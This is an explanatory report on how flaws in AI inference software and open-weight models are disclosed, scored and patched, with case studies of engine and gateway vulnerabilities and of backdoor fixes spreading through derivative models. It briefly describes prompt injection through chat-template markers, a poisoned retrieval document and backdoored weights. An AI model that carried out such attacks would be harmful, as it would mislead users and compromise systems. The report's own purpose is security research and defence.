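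The scale came out of a dispute over the severity of a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 after researchers reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users. Later that month, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the jailbreak's exact severity was still contested. Resilient Cyber reports that in Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak would have scored low for capability gain, but there was no agreed scale at the time, so this was only one side's argument.

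Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security practitioner, welcomes the scale but objects that it ignores what the model is connected to, so the same jailbreak gets the same score in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. It also objects that the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would rate. The newsletter would prefer a scale from an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author helped found that project.

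The first criticism also applies to CVSS base scores, but it is more serious for open-weight models because their developers cannot know what deployers will connect them to. A developer could estimate how easily an attack succeeds, but the deployer would have to judge its consequences.

### What a report on a model weakness has to state

For ordinary software, the CVE Program requires a record to name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. The record should also list the fixed versions. A report on a model's behaviour needs more detail, because without it a second tester may not be able to tell whether they are looking at the same problem.

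Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They also called for disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, and for a shared system that sends each report to everyone the flaw may affect. Since the form covers flaws in general, a reporter can describe a problem without first proving that it is a vulnerability.

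For an open-weight model, a useful report would include at least the following:

- **The exact version.** The hash of the weights is better than a name, because compressed and retrained copies often have similar names.
- **The settings.** These include the inference engine and its version, the instructions given to the model before the user's message, any tools or filters, and the setting that controls how much its answers vary.
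- **The test.** Others need the prompts, or a private copy if publishing them would be dangerous, and the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.
- **The success rate.** The report should give the number of attempts as well as the percentage, and the rate for comparable prompts without the attack.

The number of attempts matters because a model may give a different answer each time. If an attack works in 3 out of 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it works in 300 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%. The measured rate is 30% in both cases, but only the larger test is precise enough to show whether a later version is moderately better.

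Repeated attempts also make it harder to say that a model is fixed. Quillserve's patch rejects the malicious file every time, but retraining a model might only reduce an attack's success rate, say from 30% to 1%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would then still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A software record lists the new version as fixed, but a record for a model weakness would have to give the attack's success rate in the new version and the number of attempts used to measure it.

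### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "vulnerability" means, which more testing will not resolve. Published decisions on difficult cases would help. The CVE Board supported a proposal to put case studies on the program's website. Especially useful cases would be a tampered copy of a well-known model, a jailbreak that works on many models, and a weakness like the one CrowdStrike found in R1. Framework developers could also help by listing which uses of untrusted files they support, as TensorFlow's developers do, and by giving a feature a name like "safe mode" only if they will treat its failures as vulnerabilities.

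Other parts depend on facts that researchers could establish, such as whether assigning an identifier to a model weakness changes what deployers do. The CVE Program or a similar body could issue trial identifiers for a year, then count how many deployers found affected copies and replaced or restricted them. If deployers acted on backdoors but ignored jailbreaks, that would support NVIDIA's dividing line. Researchers could also check whether independent testers, given the same report and weights, measure similar success rates.

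If someone finds a dependable way to make models treat outside text purely as data, applications that don't use it will be at fault for prompt injection, just as websites are for SQL injection. Until then, deployers can limit what a successful attack can reach, but they cannot install a version of the model that is immune to it.

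## Whether flaws are found and fixed before they are exploited

Deployers can install a corrected inference engine or gateway only after someone has found the flaw and written a fix. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get both done before attackers learn of the flaw. For AI software, its success depends on how hard people look for flaws and whether maintainers act on them before attackers do.

### An audit of 25 AI projects

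In late 2024 the security firm Ada Logics began auditing 25 popular open-source AI projects. They included llama.cpp, Hugging Face's Transformers library and Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, paid for the audit, with support from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). Korczynski and Korczynski report that many of the projects lacked basic precautions:

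- 19 ran no security-focused static analysis, and only one ran it on every change to the code.
- 16 had no security policy, so anyone who found a flaw had no instructions for reporting it privately.
- 20 relied on outside components with known vulnerabilities, and five of these had 100 or more such components.
- Two had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously.
- None consistently had two maintainers approve a change before accepting it.
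- None verified a signature, checksum or record of origin for the data it downloaded.

The dependency figures make a few projects look worse than they were, because most of their outdated components were in example code. Users would probably update those components before running anything important.

The auditors also spent four hours reading each project's code, which they describe as a bare minimum. They found 10 vulnerabilities specific to AI. One application joined user and system messages into a single text, with markers to show where each began and ended. An attacker could type the markers into a message to make the model treat the rest of it as a system instruction. The developers could fix this by removing markers from users' messages.

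Another application answered questions about documents the user supplied. The auditors added a harmful document, which made the application give dangerous health advice and ignore the other documents. They could not trace this behavior to any line of code and knew of no way to prevent it. So maintainers cannot write a patch for every flaw, even in applications.

Fuzzing, a standard method that had been available for years, gave more encouraging results. The auditors wrote fuzz tests for one project and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs continuously. The tests began finding bugs right away and have now found nearly 50, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

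Earlier CVE records for the 25 projects also fit the view that AI software mostly needs ordinary security work. Thirteen projects had CVEs from the previous two years, and all of those flaws were of traditional types, though one could also lead to prompt injection. The other 12 projects had no CVEs, probably because they had not been tested much, as the auditors saw no sign that anyone had done security work on them. A lack of testing may also explain the shortage of AI-specific CVEs, since the auditors found 10 such flaws when they looked for them.

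The audit is nearly two years old, and some of the projects may have improved their practices. More people have also looked for flaws since then. Pwn2Own, a contest that rewards researchers for demonstrating working attacks, added a category for AI software at its Berlin event in 2025. Ollama was one of the targets, according to the conference talk *Lethal Language Models*.

### Fix rates on a bug-bounty platform

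Projects do not always fix the flaws reported to them. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, studied 6,427 reports from huntr, a platform that pays people to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the flaws in AI projects, compared with 99.7% in other projects. Reviewing an AI report took 85.7 days on average, and statistical tests indicated that this was longer than for other software.

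The difference in fix rates is very large, but the comparison is weak. The work is a short poster with preliminary results, and the two groups of reports come from different periods. The reports on other software date from September 2021 to September 2023, and those on AI software from September 2023 to February 2025. By the end of the study, maintainers of other software had had at least 17 months to fix each flaw, while maintainers of AI software had had only days or weeks to fix some of theirs.

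The platform also changed between the two periods. The security company Protect AI bought huntr in mid-2023 and made it a programme for AI software. The researchers could see only published reports, so huntr's publication rules could have affected the result. Suppose maintainers fix 60% of flaws in both periods. If the platform publishes only fixed flaws in the first period, the fix rate among published reports is 100%. If it publishes every report after a set time in the second period, the rate falls to 60%.

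About 81.5% of the AI reviews took between one and three months, and very few were faster. This pattern may reflect a deadline, such as a platform closing or publishing reports after about 90 days.

The poster therefore does not show that AI maintainers are worse at fixing flaws than others. The 50.5% figure is still worrying, because it means attackers could read about many flaws for which users had no fix. Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVE numbers assigned to AI flaws were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, partly because of NIST's backlog in 2024. A company whose scanner relied on that database would have received no warning about those flaws.

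The flaws were of familiar types. The most common, at 11.3%, was path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the folder it should use. Poor access control was second, at 7.6%.

### How long flaws stay hidden

A flaw can go unreported for years. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models and collected 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages those repositories use. The median time from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

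Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities. Django is a framework for building websites, and Ansible automates the administration of servers. The median of 56 months therefore largely describes a few long-established projects, two of which have little to do with AI, and does not establish that flaws in AI software stay hidden longer. It also cannot show how long flaws survive in vLLM, which was less than 56 months old when the study appeared.

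The same study shows better results for fixes than the huntr data. Developers had fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. Only 3.1% remained unfixed, mostly in less popular packages. Google's engineers work on TensorFlow, so these figures probably show what well-staffed projects can do.

Model publishers seem to pay less attention. Of the 33 repositories that listed the versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's code may never use the faulty part of a package, so these counts measure possible exposure. When maintainers did move to a corrected package, the median delay was 11 days.

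### LMDeploy and the first 13 hours

LMDeploy, an inference engine from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can answer questions about pictures. A user supplies a picture's web address, and the server downloads the picture. Versions before 0.12.3 did not check where the address led, so an attacker could make the server connect to an address inside the company's own network. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery.

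The claim that attackers exploited the flaw within 13 hours comes from *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) by Sysdig, a security company. Sysdig set up a decoy server running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy shortly after GitHub published the advisory in its main database on 21 April. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first was for the server's cloud credentials, and later ones checked which databases and other services the server could reach.

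The flaw was public before it appeared in GitHub's main database. LMDeploy's developers published an advisory on their project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack, and the National Vulnerability Database created a record on 20 April, about 30 hours before the attack. Sysdig measures from the GitHub database entry because people cannot easily search the advisories on individual project pages, but an attacker could have been watching LMDeploy's page.

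The decoy could not record attacks before it was online, so somebody may have attacked a real server sooner. The case shows that a deployer could have had less than a day to react to the notice in GitHub's main database, but it involves only one attacker and one decoy, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time. The advisory listed the affected file, the relevant setting and the missing check, which was enough for a capable attacker to write an exploit. Sysdig thinks AI models are making this step faster, and a model could certainly have helped. But Sysdig has no direct evidence that this attacker used one, and it sells products for detecting such attacks.

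Attackers targeted LMDeploy despite its small user base. It had 7,798 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, while the best-known engines had about ten times as many.

### Reports that llama.cpp closed without a fix

In LMDeploy's case, the developers had a fix and the users had to install it. Users of llama.cpp faced a different problem in 2026. Researchers at the security company Cyera found ten vulnerabilities in the engine. On 7 August they published the details, although five had still lacked a fix when they last checked, on 1 June. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, give this timeline:

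- **13 July 2025:** They report the first flaw, a memory overflow.
- **21 December 2025:** A new llama.cpp feature introduces two further flaws in its server.
- **5 January 2026:** The maintainers close the first report without a fix.
- **April 2026 (approximately):** The researchers report a server flaw. The maintainers close that report without a fix around May.
- **7 May 2026:** VulnCheck, which can assign CVE numbers, reserves ten for the researchers. They had first asked MITRE in October 2025 and never received any.
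- **1 June 2026:** Five of the ten flaws remain, including both server flaws.

The server flaws are use-after-free bugs caused by a feature that saves memory by unloading a model when it is not in use. One part of the program receives a request, checks that the model is loaded and starts reading the text. Reading a long text can take so long that another part treats the server as idle and releases the model's memory. The first part then tries to use the model's vocabulary at its old location, where an attacker may by then have put their own data.

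Tokarev and Itach placed their own data there in about one of every 100 attempts. They did not run commands on the server, which would have required further steps. The attack also works only if the operator has turned on the unloading feature. Even so, both flaws have a severity score of 8.1 under CVSS 3.1.

The researchers found these flaws by reading the code and drawing the steps of each part side by side to see where one could interfere with the other. Fuzzing the file loader would have missed these flaws.

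The account includes little about the maintainers' reasons. In January 2026, the maintainers closed several reports about an Android sample on the day they received them, because they had already replaced that code. They may also have thought that some other attacks involved uses they did not support, or they may have had too much to do. In January 2024, they fixed the file-format flaws reported by Databricks within six days.

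Tokarev and Itach wrote patches for the five remaining flaws and published them with a full technical explanation. Careful users could then protect themselves, but only by trusting code that the maintainers had not accepted, and attackers could read the same explanation. When maintainers decline to fix a flaw, coordinated disclosure leaves the finder with no good option. The finder can stay silent and hope nobody else discovers the flaw, or publish and hope that users protect themselves before attackers exploit it.

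A mailing-list post on Openwall's site (2026), dated 15 May, describes six flaws in the code that reads llama.cpp's model files. The person who found them published them the same day with suggested fixes, so the maintainers had no time to prepare a release before the flaws became public.

### Three flaws in LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers had fixes for its serious flaws, but attackers still exploited at least one. The gateway is an attractive target because it holds a company's passwords for several AI providers.

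The most urgent case was CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in the LiteLLM feature that connects models to outside tools. Anyone could send a made-up login, and when the normal check failed, LiteLLM fell back on a second method that let the request through. Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822* dates the advisory to 30 June 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists version 1.84.0 as the fix and gives a severity of 8.8 under CVSS 4.0. On 2 September, 64 days after the advisory, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to the newsletter CyberExperts. The attacks must have begun before then, but the listing does not establish when.

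Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that the security company Check Point published details of two more LiteLLM flaws on 13 October, and that versions 1.83.9 and later fix both. CVE-2026-35029 let anyone with an account change the gateway's settings and from there run their own code. CVE-2026-59823 let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so obtain the passwords for AI providers.

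The first of these, CVE-2026-35029, was not new in October. CodeAnt AI's sources for it include an April post to a public mailing list, and PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* lists version 1.83.0 as the fix. The October report may give a later version because that was the first to fix both flaws. An attacker who read the mailing list could have learned of the flaw roughly six months before anyone who relied on the October coverage.

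Wiz, another security company, ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on the LiteLLM gateway and other AI services, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026). *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM servers still accepted the default key, so attackers could access those servers without exploiting a flaw in the code.

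### AI models that find flaws

AI models have made it much easier to find flaws like these. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and many other open-source server programs, gives maintainers a simple method. They ask a coding agent to rank the files most likely to contain vulnerabilities. For each file, they tell the model it is in a hacking contest and must find the most serious flaw, then have it write a working attack to confirm that the flaw is real. The foundation says widely available models are good enough for this, and that attackers are not waiting for better ones.

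The number of known flaws has risen sharply. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at NIST and two universities, counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. These records cover all software, but open-source packages show a similar trend. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 advisories that GitHub had reviewed in 2026 by 23 September. In each of the previous three years, the total was below 3,700.

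The share of the increase due to AI is harder to determine. Only 2,290 of the CVE records from 2026, under 3%, name an AI system as the finder, but most records do not mention any tool. Lbath and colleagues also found a rise in reports of severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years. Where they could date the code, such reports were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. This rise fits reports that AI models can find problems that experts and fuzzers had missed.

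First-time finders received 70% of the credits for reporting flaws in 2026, up from 51% the year before. This supports the claim that public access lets more people test software, although easier discovery also helps inexperienced attackers.

### The load on maintainers

CNCF divides the work on security flaws into four stages: finding flaws, sorting the reports, writing and releasing fixes, and installing them. Most of the attention has gone to finding flaws, while many projects are stuck sorting reports. A single report can take hours or days to check, and many maintainers do this work in their spare time. If a project received 20 reports a month and each took four hours, sorting them would take up about half of a full-time job.

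Some reports of flaws are worthless. CNCF describes reports whose supposed attacks do not compile, and others in which an AI model copied part of the program, changed it, and then attacked the copy. It wants people who find flaws to read the project's threat model (its description of the attacks it tries to prevent), demonstrate each attack on the real program, propose a fix, and have a person check everything before they send a report.

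The quality of reports varies widely. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described real vulnerabilities, compared with 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. By 2026, curl's maintainer said the project was receiving many high-quality reports. Better models may therefore reduce the time maintainers waste on false reports, but each true report creates more work because someone has to fix the flaw.

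Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports from several programmes had led to a fix:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google's Big Sleep, small number of selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The figures for Big Sleep are from October 2026 and the others from November. They suggest that maintainers cope much better with a few carefully chosen reports than with thousands. But the programmes reported different kinds of flaw to different projects, and maintainers had less time to fix the more recent reports. Fix rates for bulk reports were also low before today's AI models existed. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux developers fixed only 26% of an automated fuzzing system's reports within 90 days.

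Companies that scan their own code seem to have gained more. CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for records from outside organisations. The code's owner can find a flaw, judge whether it matters and fix it without waiting for anyone else. A volunteer project can run the same scan but may not have the people to deal with the results.

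AI can also help write fixes. Segal and colleagues found traces of coding agents in repositories linked to 469 advisories, and in 448 of them the commit credited an agent. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review these advisories and 19 days to review others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. These are GitHub's review times, so they don't show whether maintainers wrote their fixes any faster.

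Google's Chrome browser provides better evidence. In 2026, its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days. But Chrome has a large paid staff, so these results may not apply to llama.cpp.

### Whether attacks have become faster

AI models can turn a published fix into an attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did this for web browsers within hours. The open-weight GLM-5.3 built attacks on six versions of Firefox using only information that was public when each version came out.

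Public records do not yet show that flaws are generally being exploited faster. Lbath and colleagues found that in every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time between a flaw's CVE record being published and the flaw being listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities was two to five days. About a quarter of the flaws, or slightly more, were already listed by the day the record appeared. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, with a median of five days compared with one or two days in earlier years.

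These figures are less reassuring than they look. The 2026 data on attacks cover only CVE records published up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3 came out. The catalogue also omits many attacks. The LMDeploy flaw was not in it when Sysdig published its report, even though Sysdig had watched someone exploit it. The typical attack was also already so fast that attackers had little room to get faster, and a company that takes a month to install updates was too slow in 2022 as well.

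The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically started before the patch was released. Most of this fall happened before AI models could find flaws in real software, so AI cannot be the main cause.

AI could also weaken coordinated disclosure by making it more likely that two people find the same flaw. By one older estimate, outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If AI raised the yearly rate tenfold, to 57%, that chance would rise to about 19%.

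Nobody has measured how often different parties now find the same flaw, but there are signs that it happens more than it used to. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as if it were already public. A project that needs three months to prepare a fix therefore has almost no time to work on it while the flaw is still secret.

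### Measurements that would show who gains

The existing figures are not enough to determine whether AI-assisted discovery helps attackers or defenders more, partly because many leave out the most important cases. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. But this median includes only flaws that were eventually fixed. If a project fixed 20 of 100 reported flaws in 30 days each and ignored the rest, its median would still be 30 days.

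A better measure would be the share of all valid reports with a released fix after 30, 90 and 180 days. Reports that maintainers closed without a fix should stay in the total, with the reason recorded. This would show whether the maintainers of a project like llama.cpp were ignoring real flaws or rejecting reports about uses they did not support. Researchers could also fairly compare AI projects with others if they used the same period and publication rules for both.

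Researchers could measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws by running decoy servers for a fixed set of AI programs all year, so that the decoys are already online when somebody announces a flaw. They should measure the time from the first public trace of the flaw, such as an advisory on a project's own page or a change to its code. The most useful result would be the share of flaws for which a fix was available before the first attack. If that share rises while the number of unfixed reports stays stable, defenders are gaining on attackers.

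Maintainers would need to record how many reports they receive, how many are valid and how long each takes to check, as CNCF suggests. Coordinators such as CERT/CC could count how often a second person reports a flaw during its embargo. A rising count would be a reason to shorten embargoes.

Someone could also repeat the audit of the 25 projects, with the same checks and the same four hours per project. To find out whether flaws are running out, the auditors would have to separate flaws in old code from those in code written since 2024, because AI also helps developers write new code faster. They could then give an AI model the same code and compare its findings with their own. CVE records would also need to include which tool found each flaw, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the change is due to AI.

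## Whether a fix reaches everyone who has a copy

A model may change hands several times before anyone uses it, so the people who run it may not know that a fix applies to them.

In a hypothetical example, a company publishes an open-weight model called Plover. Ida compresses it to fit on an ordinary office computer and uploads the smaller version to a model hub. Tomas downloads Ida's version, trains it further on notes from veterinary clinics and uploads the result. A small software firm builds Tomas's model into a product that drafts letters to pet owners. The product runs on each clinic's own server, using an inference engine called Quillserve. The clinics don't know which model or inference engine the product uses.

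### When the engine has a flaw

Quillserve's maintainers announce the adapter flaw and release a corrected version. Ida and Tomas don't need to do anything, because their files contain no Quillserve code. The firm has to notice the advisory and put the new version into its product, and the clinics have to install the update.

Public databases help the firm notice when a flaw affects its product. For one vLLM flaw, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages, lists each affected version from 0.6.5 to 0.7.3 and counts 46 other packages that depend on vLLM. The firm's dependency scanner can check its product against such a list. The clinics can do the same only if the firm has told them what the product contains.

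Companies that leave updates to a software distributor may also miss some. Debian, a widely used operating system, does not package the AI program LMCache, so its security tracker entry *CVE-2026-10813* marks the program as "NOT-FOR-US". An administrator who installs every Debian update therefore gets no fixes for LMCache. The company Chainguard does package LMCache, along with the vLLM code that LMCache uses. But Chainguard's *CGA-mf24-6wjj-6p7q* lists one vLLM flaw in that package as "Under investigation", which doesn't tell customers whether the flaw affects them.

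Repairing the software is the easy part, since the maintainers do it once for everybody. The process is most likely to fail when the fix has to reach individual copies, because a firm that supplies the software may have gone out of business or a clinic that uses it may never install updates.

### When the base weights have a backdoor

Suppose Plover's publisher discovers that someone planted a backdoor through the training data. It posts a warning on the hub with the hash of the faulty file. Compression changed the numbers in Ida's copy, so her file has a different hash, and so does Tomas's. A clinic that searched its server for the published hash would find no match.

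People therefore have to pass the warning on to each other. Ida may see it, but she probably doesn't know who downloaded her version. Tomas may have credited Ida without mentioning Plover. Even if the firm hears the warning, it cannot easily tell whether the backdoor survived Tomas's training.

Repair is also much harder. The publisher has to train Plover again without the bad data before Ida can compress the new version, and Tomas has to wait for Ida's version before he can repeat his training. He also needs clinic notes that he may have deleted. The firm might do better to switch to an unrelated model, though it would have to test its letters again.

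A fix is less likely to get through when more people have to act on it. If each does so 70% of the time, independently of the others, the engine fix, which needs only the firm and the clinic to act, gets through 49% of the time (0.7²). The corrected weights need Ida, Tomas, the firm and the clinic to act, so they get through 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The 70% is made up, and nobody has measured the real rate for models.

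### Why nobody can recall weights

A hosted model is much easier to fix. To undo its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI only had to switch its own servers back to the earlier version. Users did not have to hear about the problem or install anything.

OpenAI has no such control over gpt-oss, which it released four months later and which runs on other people's machines without contacting the company. It also could not have built in a reliable off switch, because the weights are only numbers and anyone can remove a check from the public code that runs them.

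The number of copies also grows quickly. gpt-oss-120b gets three million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. At that rate, a defect found ten days after release would already be in about a million downloads. Fewer people would be affected, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

Central control also has a disadvantage, since the faulty GPT-4o update reached users as automatically as the correction did. A bad new version of Plover would reach the clinics only if the firm chose to adopt it.

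### What removal from a hub still achieves

A publisher or hub can take a faulty model down, which stops new downloads from the place most people look. This helps most when someone catches the problem early, such as when an attacker's tampered copy has been up for only a few hours. Removal also interrupts systems that fetch the model from the hub each time they start, and the resulting error may be the first sign their operators have that something is wrong.

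Removing a model from the hub cannot stop anyone who already has the file from uploading it again under another name. Deleting the whole page can also do harm, because people lose the hash and description they need to work out whether their own model came from the removed one. It would be better to remove only the weights and leave the page up with a warning. The hub should also keep the name reserved so that an attacker cannot register it and supply a malicious file to every system that still downloads the old model by name.

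Removing the faulty version of Plover would stop new people from compressing it. Ida's and Tomas's models would stay up unlabeled unless the hub knew they were derivatives and decided to remove or label them too.

### Counting the connections

In *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues tried to map how models and code depend on each other. They gathered 373,634 models from Hugging Face between February 2023 and January 2024, along with 39,115 code repositories from GitHub. Three automatic scanners reported 6,751,739 vulnerabilities in the code.

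The study's map is less complete than these totals suggest. Only 6,554 of the repositories came from links on model pages. Most of the rest, 28,067, were forks, or copies made by GitHub users, of Hugging Face's own 111 repositories. The paper is also inconsistent about how many models had a link. It reports 241,403 models and calls this 11% of the collection, but that number would be 65%. Its figures for individual types of model add up to about 47,000, so 11% is probably closer. A flaw in a linked repository might therefore concern about six models on average, or about 37 if 241,403 is right.

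The scanners' count needs even more caution. About 86% of the findings were in the forks, where a scanner reports the same line of code again in every copy. The scanners rated 83% of all findings as low severity. They also work by matching patterns, so one rule, for example, flags the use of pickle even in a program that only opens files it wrote itself. None of the scanners examined the weights.

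The study is more useful as evidence that most models lack links to their code. If only about one in nine has such a link, a researcher who finds a flaw in a repository cannot use the hub to warn most of the people whose models depend on that code.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Outsiders can count AI software that its operators have left open to the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September survey by the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the network addresses where programs answer requests. Only 2%, or about 735, had HTTP authentication, a login check in front of the service.

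Some programs check logins themselves after accepting a request, so a stranger could not necessarily use all of the other 98%. Intruder tested access more directly by sending "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. A gate does not guarantee protection either, since some LiteLLM servers accepted the default key.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely with the method. A scan by the security company Rapid7 in November 2026 found 7,675, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,000, and another scan found 175,000, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. Repeating the same search later can also give a very different result. A query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 when insecurestack repeated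 it in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama. The real number has probably grown as well, since Underhill's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) reports that increase over nine months.

Rapid7's scan gives some idea of how closely owners watch their servers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, showed signs of access by outsiders. On 3,091 of them, the list of installed models included odd names like "zzvitals-beacon", which strangers had apparently added. Some of these entries dated from June and were still there in November. Owners who don't notice such entries for five months probably don't read security advisories either, though none of these counts shows how many servers run outdated software.

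Rapid7 found names on 55 servers that contained the locations of password files and other sensitive data. The method resembled an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. But Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers were running, so it could not say whether the attack had worked.

Open servers also lead to copies that nobody counts. Some of the servers LeakIX found held models that companies had trained further, and outsiders could download them. If one of those models turned out to have a backdoor, its owner would not know who else to warn.

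### How one mistake got into many engines

Developers copy code as well as models, and fixing the original does not fix the copies. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described a large case of this.

Many inference engines use the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between the machines that run a model. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into an object. As with pickled model files, whoever writes the message can make the receiving machine run commands. The engines did not check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the right network port could attack them.

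Oligo Security first saw the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack, then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both projects. The evidence of copying is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA, whose developers may have chosen the function independently because it was convenient.

Meta had replaced pickle by October 2024. The developers of vLLM and TensorRT-LLM dealt with the problem in May 2025, and Modular did so in June, eight months after Meta. During those months, anyone who read about Meta's fix could have looked for the same function in other engines. When Oligo Security published its account, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none.

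The four repaired programs have four different CVE numbers, although programs that contain the same copied code should share one. Whoever assigned the numbers may not have known about the copying, or may have thought the code had changed too much to share a number. A company that ran SGLang and searched for vLLM's number would have found no sign that it was at risk.

The mistake has kept recurring, even within a single project. In March 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed it in the software's integration with Mooncake, a system for sharing cached results between machines. Six weeks later they disclosed a second instance in the same integration, and OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) rates this second flaw 10.0, the maximum severity.

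SGLang had a similar history. In March 2026 CERT/CC published two more flaws of this kind in SGLang. Orca Security wrote at the time that SGLang's maintainers had not responded and that no patch existed. Version 0.5.10 later fixed both flaws, but in July INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described the same mistake in another part of SGLang.

Incomplete records can make this worse. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* lists the flaw in versions of the engine KTransformers up to 0.5.3, but OSV's *CVE-2026-63767*, from July 2026, describes what appears to be the same flaw in versions up to 0.6.3. A user who read only the first record could reasonably conclude that version 0.6 was safe. That record may have stopped at 0.5.3 because it was the newest version at the time.

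### LMCache

LMCache stores the KV cache, the intermediate results of vLLM and similar engines. Several engines can share one LMCache server, which also receives messages through ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in this server, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October. The flaw had no fix and affected every version from 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. Version 0.3.9 was a year old by then.

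The server unpacked part of each message with pickle before checking the message's type, so a single message could run commands. In the official container images, those commands had full administrator rights. The engine LMDeploy had the same fault in its own code, which checked the type only after unpacking, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

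By default, LMCache's server accepted connections only from its own machine. But the project's example set-up for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made it listen on every network connection. Anyone who based their set-up on the example would have opened the server to the rest of their network, perhaps without realising.

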